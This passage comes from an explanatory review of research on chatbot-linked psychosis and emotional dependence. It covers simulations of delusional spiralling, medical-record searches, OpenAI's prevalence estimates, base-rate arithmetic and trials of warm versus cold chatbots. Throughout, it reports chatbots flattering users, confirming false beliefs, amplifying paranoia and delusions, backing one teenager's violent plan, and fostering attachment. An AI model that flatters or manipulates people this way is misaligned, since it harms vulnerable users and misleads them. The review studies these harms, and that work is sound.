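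The paper's title makes the result sound more alarming than it is. The users who spiralled in large numbers reasoned correctly from a false assumption about the chatbot. Bayes' rule limits the danger for a user who has been warned and whose assumptions are right. If she starts at 50%, she will become 99% certain of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply, in effect, that even a very small increase in the rate of spiralling can harm many people when a billion use the product.

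Real people may make less use of a warning than the simulated user does. Chandra and colleagues point to two men whose chat logs appeared in the *New York Times*. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men continued to spiral even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. In other studies the paper cites, some people who noticed the flattery became more sceptical, but others accepted or even welcomed it.

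The model's outcome also depends heavily on the user's initial belief. Someone who gives an odd idea a 1% chance would voice it in about one round in a hundred, and in nearly all the other rounds a sycophantic chatbot would confirm what she already rightly believes. This may be one reason most people who use sycophantic chatbots do not spiral. The calculation in which a belief rose from 1% to 91% applies only to a user who keeps raising an idea she considers almost certainly false. Grief, curiosity, a game of make-believe or the early stages of an illness could lead someone to do that.

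A belief held with 99% confidence is not necessarily a delusion, since the simulated user would give it up after receiving enough contrary facts. The model leaves out mood, sleep and other people, so it describes how a person might become confidently wrong but doesn't explain why some of these people become ill.

### What researchers have observed in people

Dohnány and colleagues ran their own simulation using copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch, and the worker's level of paranoia about this varied. Another played a chatbot that responded in one of six ways, ranging from feeding the suspicion to asking open questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

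In 300 conversations between a chatbot and a language model acting as the user, more paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more in the user's next message, with a coefficient of 0.37. The user's influence on the chatbot was slightly stronger, at 0.45. Both figures account for how paranoid each side already was. The result shows that a chatbot can pick up a suspicion and repeat it back to the user, but it is weak evidence about people, because the simulated user had the same tendency as the chatbot to continue in the tone of the conversation.

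*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives evidence that a chatbot's replies can keep people confident in a wrong idea. In the experiment, 557 volunteers saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another example from a chatbot. A volunteer who guessed "increases by 2" might receive 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule, or 2-8-14, which fits only the true rule.

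| How the chatbot chose its examples | Volunteers who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the volunteer's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the volunteer's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no instructions on how to choose (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The uninstructed chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. The rise in confidence was small (d = 0.24), and most of the contrast with people who saw random examples comes from the large fall in those people's confidence. In this task, the chatbot mainly kept people from seeing evidence that would have made them doubt a wrong guess. Another group used a chatbot that was told to praise them warmly but not how to choose examples, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The choice of examples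 may therefore matter more than the praise.

Batista and Griffiths also proved that a rational person learns nothing from such examples. If a chatbot generates evidence on the assumption that the user's guess is right, the evidence will fit the guess even if the guess is wrong. For example, if 100 users each give a false rule a 30% chance and the true rule 70%, about 30 of them will name the false rule, receive examples that fit it and become almost certain of it. The other 70 will become almost certain of the true rule. The users are now more certain, but their average belief in the false rule is still 30%, so as a group they are no closer to the truth.

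The puzzle took a median of about five minutes and had no stakes, so it cannot show that the same process would lead a person into psychosis. Testing that experimentally would be unethical, so Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for traces of the loop in chat logs from 19 people with delusions. The study of delusional spirals described above had the same number of users and almost the same number of messages. Mehta, Moore and colleagues used a language model to mark the messages that endorsed a delusion, then tested which earlier messages helped predict them.

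In their statistical model, the user and the chatbot can each influence the other's later messages and their own. The influence of each delusional message fades over the following turns, but it adds to that of the next one if that message arrives soon enough. A version without the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the logs much worse. The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but halved in about half a turn, while the chatbot's influence on the user was weaker and took 0.8 turns to halve.

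The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasted longer, with a half-life of 2.5 turns, and had the largest total effect of the four influences over whole conversations. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion. If the earlier messages cause this increase, starting a new conversation should weaken the loop, at least when the chatbot has no memory of the old one.

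In these results, delusional messages from the chatbot tend to precede delusional messages from the user, which is necessary for a causal effect but does not prove one. For example, a sleepless night could make a user more delusional hour by hour, and the chatbot's replies could become more delusional shortly before or after the user's messages do. The labels are also imperfect. For about a third of the user messages that the language model labeled delusional, most human raters disagreed. Like the earlier study, this one has no comparison group.

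Researchers have observed agreement and elaboration in real conversations. In a brief puzzle, they found that people kept wrong guesses and became slightly more confident in them. There is much less evidence on sleep and isolation, which none of these studies measured, and no experiment has followed a person through the whole loop.

### When the illness comes first

The heavy chatbot use could also be an early sign of the illness, like the showers in Karthik Sarma's example. The scoping review notes that early in a first psychotic episode, people often ask search engines about their delusional perceptions, and chatbots can now replace search engines. The person would then become more convinced during the conversation because the illness was getting worse, whatever the chatbot replied.

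*AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary that draws on delusions about earlier media, similarly treats AI psychosis as a familiar illness in a modern form. It accepts, however, that an interactive program makes collusion with a delusion easier. Augustin and colleagues, who favour the idea of a spiral, agree that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused delusions. They also regard *folie à deux* as only a metaphor, because a chatbot has no beliefs to share.

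Illness and feedback can act together, so it helps to ask what the chatbot contributed in each case. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, and two co-authors distinguished four roles a chatbot can play in a 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The examples below follow Torous's explanation in the Harvard Gazette article *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026).

| Role of the chatbot | What it means | Example |
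|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | It triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them | A person who was unlikely to become ill starts using a chatbot and develops psychosis |
| Amplifier | It worsens an existing illness | A person who is managing a diagnosed illness well stays up all night for a make-believe romance with a chatbot, sleeps less and withdraws from others |
| Co-author | It helps to develop a story that encourages risky acts | A British teenager breached Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot had supported his plan |
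| Object | It becomes the subject of the delusion | A person who is developing schizophrenia comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers |

One patient can fit several of these descriptions, because "catalyst" and "amplifier" concern the cause of the illness, while "co-author" and "object" concern the content of the beliefs. In the San Francisco patient's first episode, the chatbot was a co-author because it helped build the delusion, and it may also have been a catalyst. By her second episode, it was also an object, because she believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone.

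What would have happened without the chatbot depends on which role it played. Torous expects that the person who attributes supernatural powers to a chatbot would probably develop schizophrenia even if someone took it away. The person kept awake by a make-believe romance might well have stayed stable without the chatbot. Torous considers true catalysts very rare and hard to prove, especially from media reports, which may omit a family history of psychosis.

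Augustin and colleagues suspect that catalysts and amplifiers also work through different processes. In someone with a psychotic illness, a chatbot's replies may act on an existing tendency to find significance in trivial things. They think the process in a previously healthy person is more like the way people gradually come to accept a conspiracy theory or a cult's teachings when nobody nearby disagrees. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues resemble this second process more closely, because the simulated user starts out with no illness.

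## How common are acute episodes, and how many would have happened anyway?

Two research teams have searched psychiatric records for patients whose illness seemed to involve a chatbot, and OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week. All the percentages are far below 1%. Some of the people counted would have fallen ill without using a chatbot, so these percentages don't measure how often chatbots cause acute episodes.

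### Two searches of medical records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed that more patients were arriving with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson, Vassall and colleagues then searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026 (*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, 2026).

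The team extracted notes with AI-related keywords and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two researchers read the notes and discarded incidental matches, which left 73 patients. The notes for 28 of them described chatbot use that had made the psychosis worse, and the team classed these cases as AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions that involved AI but no documented chatbot use. The remaining 17 had used AI for something neutral, such as looking up recipes.

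The 28 cases are 0.013% of the patients, or about 1 in 7,700. The percentage is low partly because the patients include everyone in mental health care, including people treated for anxiety or depression. If 5% of the patients had a psychotic disorder (an invented figure), the same 28 cases would be 0.26% of that group.

Bergson and colleagues also sorted the cases by the four roles that Torous and colleagues described. They judged the chatbot to be an amplifier in 18 cases (64%), an object in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in none. One case fitted no role. Perhaps they found no co-author cases because doctors' notes, unlike the chat logs in the San Francisco case, rarely include what the chatbot wrote.

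Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of patients with AI-related delusions but no documented use and 18% of those with neutral use. But people in a first psychotic episode may have had earlier psychiatric problems. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, including at least 14 of the 17 in their first episode.

All but four of the cases date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, a period that covers a little over half of the search window. That model's sycophancy could be one reason, but more people were also using chatbots by then, and clinicians were probably more likely to record a patient's mention of one. ChatGPT appears by name in the notes for only 15 of the 28 cases.

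The other search covered the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT suggested (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*).

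The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read all the notes, looking for signs that chatbot use had contributed to symptoms, and discussed their disagreements to reach a consensus. They identified possible harm in 38 patients. The most common kind was worsened delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). A few patients had worsened mania, and some used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts. Thirty-two patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

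The 11 patients with delusions amount to about 20 in every 100,000, compared with 13 in every 100,000 at Vanderbilt. The two rates are close, but both depend on what clinicians wrote down. According to Petrova, doctors in the Danish system do not routinely ask patients about technology use. Chatbots appeared in the notes of only 0.23% of patients. If just 10% of the patients had used one, almost 98% of those users would be absent from the notes.

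Chatbot use among patients is probably more common than that, at least in the United States. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* describes an American Psychological Association survey in which as many as 77% of psychologists reported that their patients use AI. Most of this use may be harmless, so it would be wrong to scale up the 38 Danish cases in proportion. Patients whose delusions involve ChatGPT are also more likely to tell a doctor about it than patients who use it for cooking.

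### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI can look for signs of distress in users' conversations, including those of people who never see a doctor. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group, so the percentages can't be added to get a total.

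ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives 0.07% of them as 560,000 people and 0.15% as about 1.2 million. These numbers are large enough to justify better safeguards, whatever the cause of the distress.

OpenAI's estimates are also uncertain. The company acknowledges that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 200 of every million users really showed signs of psychosis or mania. If OpenAI's system caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others, it would flag 180 people correctly and about 500 by mistake. The reported share would be 0.068%, almost exactly OpenAI's figure, but nearly three quarters of the flagged users would have shown no such signs. OpenAI has not published the error rates needed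 to check this invented example, and it warns that later estimates may not be comparable with these.

Converting the weekly share into a yearly one also requires knowing how long the signs last. The yearly share would be 0.07% if the same users showed them every week, and about 3.6% if different users did each week.

### Why the figures do not measure the same thing

The most important differences between the three sources are in what they count and how a case comes to light.

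| | Vanderbilt records | Danish records | OpenAI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a case | Chatbot use that worsened a diagnosed psychosis | Any possible contribution to symptoms | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause |
| Out of whom | Patients in mental health care | Patients of the psychiatric services | ChatGPT users active that week |
| Period | About three years and four months | Nearly three years | One week |
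| How a case comes to light | A clinician mentions AI in a note | A clinician writes "chatbot" or "ChatGPT" in a note | A system flags the conversation |
| Share | 0.013% | 0.07% (0.02% for delusions) | 0.07% |

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates. But their figure is a share of patients over three years, while OpenAI's similar figure of 0.01% is the share of messages in a week that show signs of psychosis or mania. Because the two measure different things, their similarity doesn't support either one. The Danish figure for all kinds of harm also happens to match OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users, but that match isn't evidence either.

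The two sources also differ on which harms are more common. The Danish team found more patients with worsened delusions than with suicidal thoughts, while OpenAI estimates that suicidal planning is about twice as common as psychosis or mania. Both can be right because OpenAI's figure includes anyone who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan, even if every reply was helpful, while the Danish team counted only patients for whom the chatbot might have made matters worse.

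### How many cases coincidence would produce

Even a complete count of people who became psychotic while using a chatbot would include many whose illness was unrelated to the chatbot. The number of unrelated cases depends on how often psychosis begins in the general population. In *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019) combined studies of people aged 18 to 64 and estimated that 26.6 of every 100,000 develop a first psychotic disorder each year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). All the studies predate ChatGPT, so it could not have affected the estimate.

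The expected number of coincidental cases is the number of users multiplied by this rate:

1,000,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 = 266,000 a year

A billion adult users would include about 266,000 new cases of psychosis a year, or roughly 5,100 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. If all of these users used a chatbot weekly, relatives could find recent conversations on almost every patient's phone.

Many of those conversations would also be long and personal. Ueda's *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* describes an October 2025 survey of 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49, which classed 5.5% of them as heavy users of AI for mental health concerns. Heavy use meant, for example, using it every day or for at least an hour on three or four days a week. If 5.5% of the 266,000 new patients were also heavy users, about 14,600 people a year would, by chance alone, develop psychosis while using AI heavily for mental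 health concerns. The documented cases are far fewer, so their number is not evidence that chatbots cause psychosis.

Masley, a blogger, makes a similar argument about religious delusions. He assumes that 10,000 of a billion weekly chatbot users have come to believe that a chatbot is God. He finds this unsurprising because he estimates that about 2.25 million of the billion were already prone to religious delusions. His argument is a good reason not to treat the number of cases as proof of harm, but it does not show that chatbots are harmless, because people prone to delusions are also the people a chatbot would be most likely to make ill.

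The background rate of psychosis is less certain than the calculation suggests. Healio (2017) describes an international study in which the yearly rate ranged from 6 per 100,000 people in Santiago, Spain, to 46.1 in Paris. Among a billion users, these rates would give between 60,000 and 461,000 cases a year. The study found the highest rates among men aged 18 to 24. If chatbot users are younger than the general population, more of them would become psychotic by coincidence than the average rate implies.

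The measured rate also depends on how cases are counted. Jongsma and colleagues found much higher rates in studies based on population registers, which cover a whole health system, than in studies that count people when they first contact a service. To find out whether chatbots have raised the rate, researchers would need to count cases the same way before and after people began using chatbots.

### What would count as an excess

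An excess is the number of cases among chatbot users beyond what would be expected among similar people who do not use chatbots. A larger excess would be easier to detect. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander estimates that about 1 in 100,000 people develop AI psychosis each year on a strict definition, and 1 in 10,000 on a loose one. These estimates are rough, but they help illustrate the difference between a small excess and a larger one.

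A city with a million working-age adults would expect 266 new cases each year. If cases occur independently, their number varies by chance with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average, here about 16, so in most years the city would have between 234 and 298 cases. Alexander's strict estimate would add 10 cases, too few to distinguish from chance variation. If his loose estimate described new illness caused by chatbots, it would add 100 cases, enough for local psychiatrists to notice.

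In theory, small effects are easier to detect in larger populations. Among 200 million adults, the expected number of cases is 53,200 and the standard deviation is only about 230, so 2,000 extra cases would stand out. But an increase of that size, about 4%, could also come from migration or from a change in how hospitals record diagnoses. A researcher would have to rule these out before attributing the increase to chatbots.

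Counting first episodes would miss some of the harm. If a chatbot worsens an existing illness, which was the most common pattern at Vanderbilt, the harm will appear as more relapses and longer hospital stays. A chatbot might also bring forward an illness that would have started two years later. The number of new cases would then rise only temporarily, although each person affected would have lost two healthy years.

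In 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, the researchers saw the chatbot as an amplifier or an object. Most of these patients would probably have been ill without it, though perhaps less severely. The three catalyst cases are the most likely examples of an illness that would not otherwise have occurred, but the researchers relied on clinicians' notes and could not rule out that a first episode was about to begin anyway.

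### Why psychiatrists disagree about the scale

When Torous began reading about AI psychosis in the news, he expected a wave of patients at his clinic in Boston, but none came. He told the Harvard Gazette that what psychiatrists see in emergency departments and outpatient clinics seems very different from the press reports, and that patients are not coming to hospital and blaming AI.

This is good evidence against a large increase in new psychosis, but weak evidence against a small one. A service that averages 200 first episodes a year will treat from about 170 to 230 through chance alone. If chatbots added 4%, the eight extra patients a year would be too few for staff to notice against that variation, though someone like Torous should have noticed a 50% increase by now.

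Patients who lack insight into their illness are also unlikely to blame AI, and doctors can miss the connection even when a patient raises it. The man who became manic while writing his master's thesis told emergency staff that some of his ideas had developed in exchanges with ChatGPT, but they did not ask further. He recognised the importance of those exchanges about six months after he left hospital, when he read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist.

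In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard, who co-wrote the report on that patient and the Danish records study, calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". He fears the problem is more common than most people think. He also says the number of notes describing possible harm has risen partly because staff have become more aware of the technology, so the rise in notes overstates any rise in cases.

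Individual clinicians have reported more cases than patient records would suggest. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to the *New York Times*, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. One Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in a single year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. The search of Vanderbilt's records found only 28 cases across the whole centre in more than three years, which suggests that many cases go unrecorded. A forensic psychiatrist in California reported that chatbots had intensified delusions in two of about 30 people she had evaluated for violent felony charges.

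Clinicians who have seen such cases are more likely to respond to a journalist, so these accounts can't be used to estimate how common the cases are. They do support Østergaard's view that records are incomplete. Østergaard and Torous disagree less than it seems, because Torous mainly doubts that chatbots often make healthy people psychotic, while Østergaard also counts patients whose existing illness got worse.

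### Who is most vulnerable

The Vanderbilt results point to people in the early stages of a psychotic illness. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that the first symptoms are confusing and that people who have them are "hungry for answers". By contrast, someone who has lived with schizophrenia for ten years may have learned to distrust certain thoughts.

Much of the difference between first-episode patients and the others could arise even if both groups were equally vulnerable. Doctors usually take a more detailed history when a patient first becomes psychotic, to find out what has changed, and they may be more likely to ask about chatbots. The comparison groups were also very small, with only three first-episode patients among the 17 neutral users.

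Age and sex are less informative. The patients with AI psychosis had a median age of 27.5, compared with 36.5 for those who had delusions about AI without documented use. But the neutral users had a median age of 29, so the difference may reflect who uses chatbots. Two thirds of the patients with AI psychosis were men, as were nearly nine in ten of the neutral users. First psychotic episodes are most common in young men anyway, so the patients would have much the same profile if their chatbot use were coincidental.

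Bergson and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in earlier hospital admissions, medication or suicide attempts. With so few patients, they could have missed quite large differences. For example, 57% of the patients with AI psychosis had been in a psychiatric hospital before, compared with 82% of the neutral users, but that gap was not statistically significant.

People with an established illness may be at risk too. Østergaard advises caution for anyone with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. His data can't be used to estimate how much greater their risk is, because everyone in the Danish records was already a psychiatric patient. Torous focuses instead on features of the conversations: thousands of messages, a belief that the chatbot is sentient and perhaps the use of voice. These features often appear in public reports of harm,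 but those reports, like the chat logs of the 19 users, have no comparison group.

Surveys can reach people outside hospitals. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) examines how a person's risk of psychosis relates to how often and why they use AI, and to exchanges that involve possible delusions. This cross-sectional survey measured risk and use at the same time, so it can help identify a vulnerable group but cannot rule out that psychosis risk led to AI use rather than the reverse.

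The figures on suicidal thoughts are clearer. In Ueda's survey, the odds of heavy use were 2.42 times as high among people who had thought about suicide in the past year as among those who had not. If 15% of adults had such thoughts (an invented figure) and 5.5% were heavy users, about 28% of heavy users would have them. Suicidal crises would then be more common among heavy users than in the general population even if chatbots caused none of them.

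Among the 511 respondents to the same survey who used AI for support and had ever seen a mental health professional, 28% felt they had been seeing professionals less often since they started using AI for the same purpose. If these people later became seriously ill, a record search might find no recent notes.

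## Does regular use make people emotionally dependent or lonelier?

Some people who use AI for emotional support say they now see mental health professionals less often, but a survey cannot establish that the chatbot caused the change. Several research teams have therefore run controlled experiments in which volunteers used chatbots for two to four weeks, and others have followed regular users for about a year. In the experiments, people grew more attached to a chatbot that behaved like a friend than to a distant one, but their loneliness hardly changed. Outside the experiments, heavy users tend to be lonelier, perhaps partly because lonely people turn to chatbots more.

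### Two British trials of warm and cold chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In one, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 different adults had a single session and answered more questions after a month without further contact. The AI Security Institute's figure of 33% for emotional use of AI comes from the first group's answers before their trial began.

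Every participant talked to a version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. The researchers varied how strongly its replies encouraged a relationship with the user. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

To control this behaviour, the researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity as it processes text:

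steered activity = normal activity + λ × steering vector

The researchers trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding one. Adding the vector makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. For each participant, the researchers randomly set the vector's strength, λ, to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged.

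Written instructions can also make a chatbot warmer, but users can override them by asking it to behave differently. When simulated users did this, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The four-week trial also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without notes on their earlier conversations. About 91% of those who began the trial completed it, and dropout was similar in all groups, so the groups remained comparable.

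The steering also raised the model's average sycophancy score on standard tests, from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trials used a narrower range of strengths, but their warmer chatbots were probably also more inclined to agree with people. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore be due to sycophancy.

### Attachment as the appeal fades

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can come to want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which they assessed by asking people each week how much they agreed that they felt sad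 the week's conversations were over.

In the first session, people found the warm chatbots (those with a positive λ) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (those with a negative λ). By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points over the month, while ratings of the cold ones rose by about 3.6. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore happened because people came to find the cold ones more engaging. People found warm and cold chatbots equally helpful throughout.

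Over the whole month, separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm chatbots than with the cold ones. Participants were randomly assigned to the chatbots, so this is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment. Distress also rose by 1.9 points a week across all groups, and faster with the warm chatbots. The researchers' estimates imply that the gap between warm and cold grew by a little under 3 points from the first week to the last.

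This rise is harder to interpret because it came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. In earlier weeks, someone who felt sad on Friday knew that the conversations would resume on Monday. Participants might therefore have been sadder at the end because the conversations were ending, without having grown steadily more attached to the chatbot. The trend in liking is more reliable, since it rests on 20 ratings per person instead of four.

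Other signs of attachment were mixed. People's ratings of how well they felt understood were 10 points higher on average with the warm chatbots, but fell over the month with all the chatbots, and faster with the warm ones. The topic of conversation mattered more for reliance, which covered acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to consult it between sessions. People who discussed personal matters scored 7 points higher on reliance in the first week than those who discussed policy, and 10 points higher by the fourth week.

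Kirk and colleagues also let participants choose, at the end of the study, between leaving at once and spending unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% did so after one session. Some were probably just being polite, but those who said goodbye reported far more separation distress (65.6 points against 35.9). On average, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm chatbots than to cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version.

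After a month of using a warm chatbot, people also rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used a cold one. A single session had no detectable effect on this rating a month later.

The researchers then sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23.0% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers regard as a sign that dependency is forming. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who have personal conversations with a warm chatbot instead of policy conversations with a cold one.

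These figures are easy to overinterpret because the method counted any rise or fall, however small, and distress rose for most people as the study ended. Someone who had become slightly bored with the chatbot but felt a little sad on the last day could be counted in the 23.0%. That share is far above the 0.15% of weekly users in whom OpenAI detects heightened attachment, mainly because the study's threshold was much lower. The figures don't show whether any of these people were clinically addicted.

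### More warmth does not always mean more attachment

Appeal, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked when the chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5) and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood may put off someone who would welcome a friendly tone.

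Because the researchers assigned the settings at random, this curved dose-response relationship is not evidence against a causal effect. But a study that compared only the coldest chatbot with the warmest would underestimate how much attachment a moderately warm one can produce.

Commercial chatbots may be close to the peak. The researchers used a language model to score the relationship-seeking in replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as the researchers' own chatbot at a λ of 0.28. They tested only five settings, so they could not locate the peak precisely, and the same λ might not have the same effect in a more capable model.

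### Effects on loneliness and mental health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Warm and cold chatbots led to practically the same scores, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

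These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects of a chatbot's manner over four weeks. Because both groups used a chatbot, the comparison does not show whether using one at all makes a difference.

People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. At that difference, only about 52% of the personal group would score below the policy group's average.

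The reason may be that personal conversations failed to help, not that they did harm. People who had discussed personal matters for a month were about as healthy emotionally as people in the single-session trial, who had talked to the chatbot only once, while people who had discussed policy for a month were slightly healthier. (The paper puts this gain at 0.09 standard deviations but gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, which does not fit that estimate well.) But people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so other differences between the samples could explain the pattern.

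Just after a conversation, people who had talked to a warm chatbot were in a better mood than those who had talked to a cold one, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this benefit shrank over the month. A user could reasonably conclude from this that the chatbot was helping, even though the questionnaires showed no lasting gain.

Warm chatbots also changed what people believed about AI. Participants still regarded the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, but those with a warm one moved 14 points towards "friend". Their belief that AI systems are truly conscious was about 5 points higher after the month, while a single session had no detectable effect on that belief. All 19 users in the chat-log study of delusions treated their chatbots as sentient, but the shift in the trial was much milder, and most participants still doubted that AI is conscious.

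Giving the chatbot notes on earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed the difference. Lawyers in the California suits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT's memory helped make users dependent. The trial provides little support for this claim, but it was a weak test, because the notes covered only four weeks of short conversations and a chatbot might store much more about someone who confides in it daily for a year.

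### When people choose how much to talk

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of similar length with ChatGPT, run by a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. The team analysed data from 981 people it had asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. It randomly assigned them to type, talk to a version with a neutral voice or talk to one with an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

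The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Neither the type of voice nor the topic had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. Spoken replies did not lead to significantly more dependence than text. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not detect an effect that ChatGPT had on all participants.

Participants who talked for longer than the required five minutes had worse results on all four outcomes. The study assigned the voice and topic at random, but participants chose how long to talk, so this finding is not evidence of cause and effect in the way that a difference between the assigned groups would have been.

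Suppose a quarter of the participants are lonely throughout the month and talk to ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day, while the others are less lonely and talk for five. The heavy users will be lonelier at the end even if the chatbot has had no effect. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would remove this error, but not errors caused by changes in people's lives during the month. For example, a participant whose marriage breaks down in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and also end the month lonelier than she began.

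People who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it also tended to be more dependent on it. Trust could lead to dependence, or people could come to trust a chatbot because they rely on it. Heavy use may still do harm, but this trial did not test that directly because it did not assign anyone to heavy use. The link between heavy use and poor outcomes is a good reason to run such a test.

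### Preferences for AI over human support

Two papers from 2026 report that a month of chatbot use made people more willing to confide in AI. Both analyze the same 981 participants from the MIT and OpenAI trial, so they are not independent evidence. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares participants' preferences before and after the month for discussing personal issues with AI, a human, both or neither.

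| Assigned topic | Would choose AI (before → after) | Would choose a human (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The differences between topics are better evidence of cause than the link with heavy use, because topics were assigned at random. But only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, mostly because the others had missed tasks or surveys or used the chatbot too little. Removing people after random assignment can make the groups less alike, and the personal group was much keener on AI at the start than the impersonal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for this difference but could not adjust for any they had not measured.

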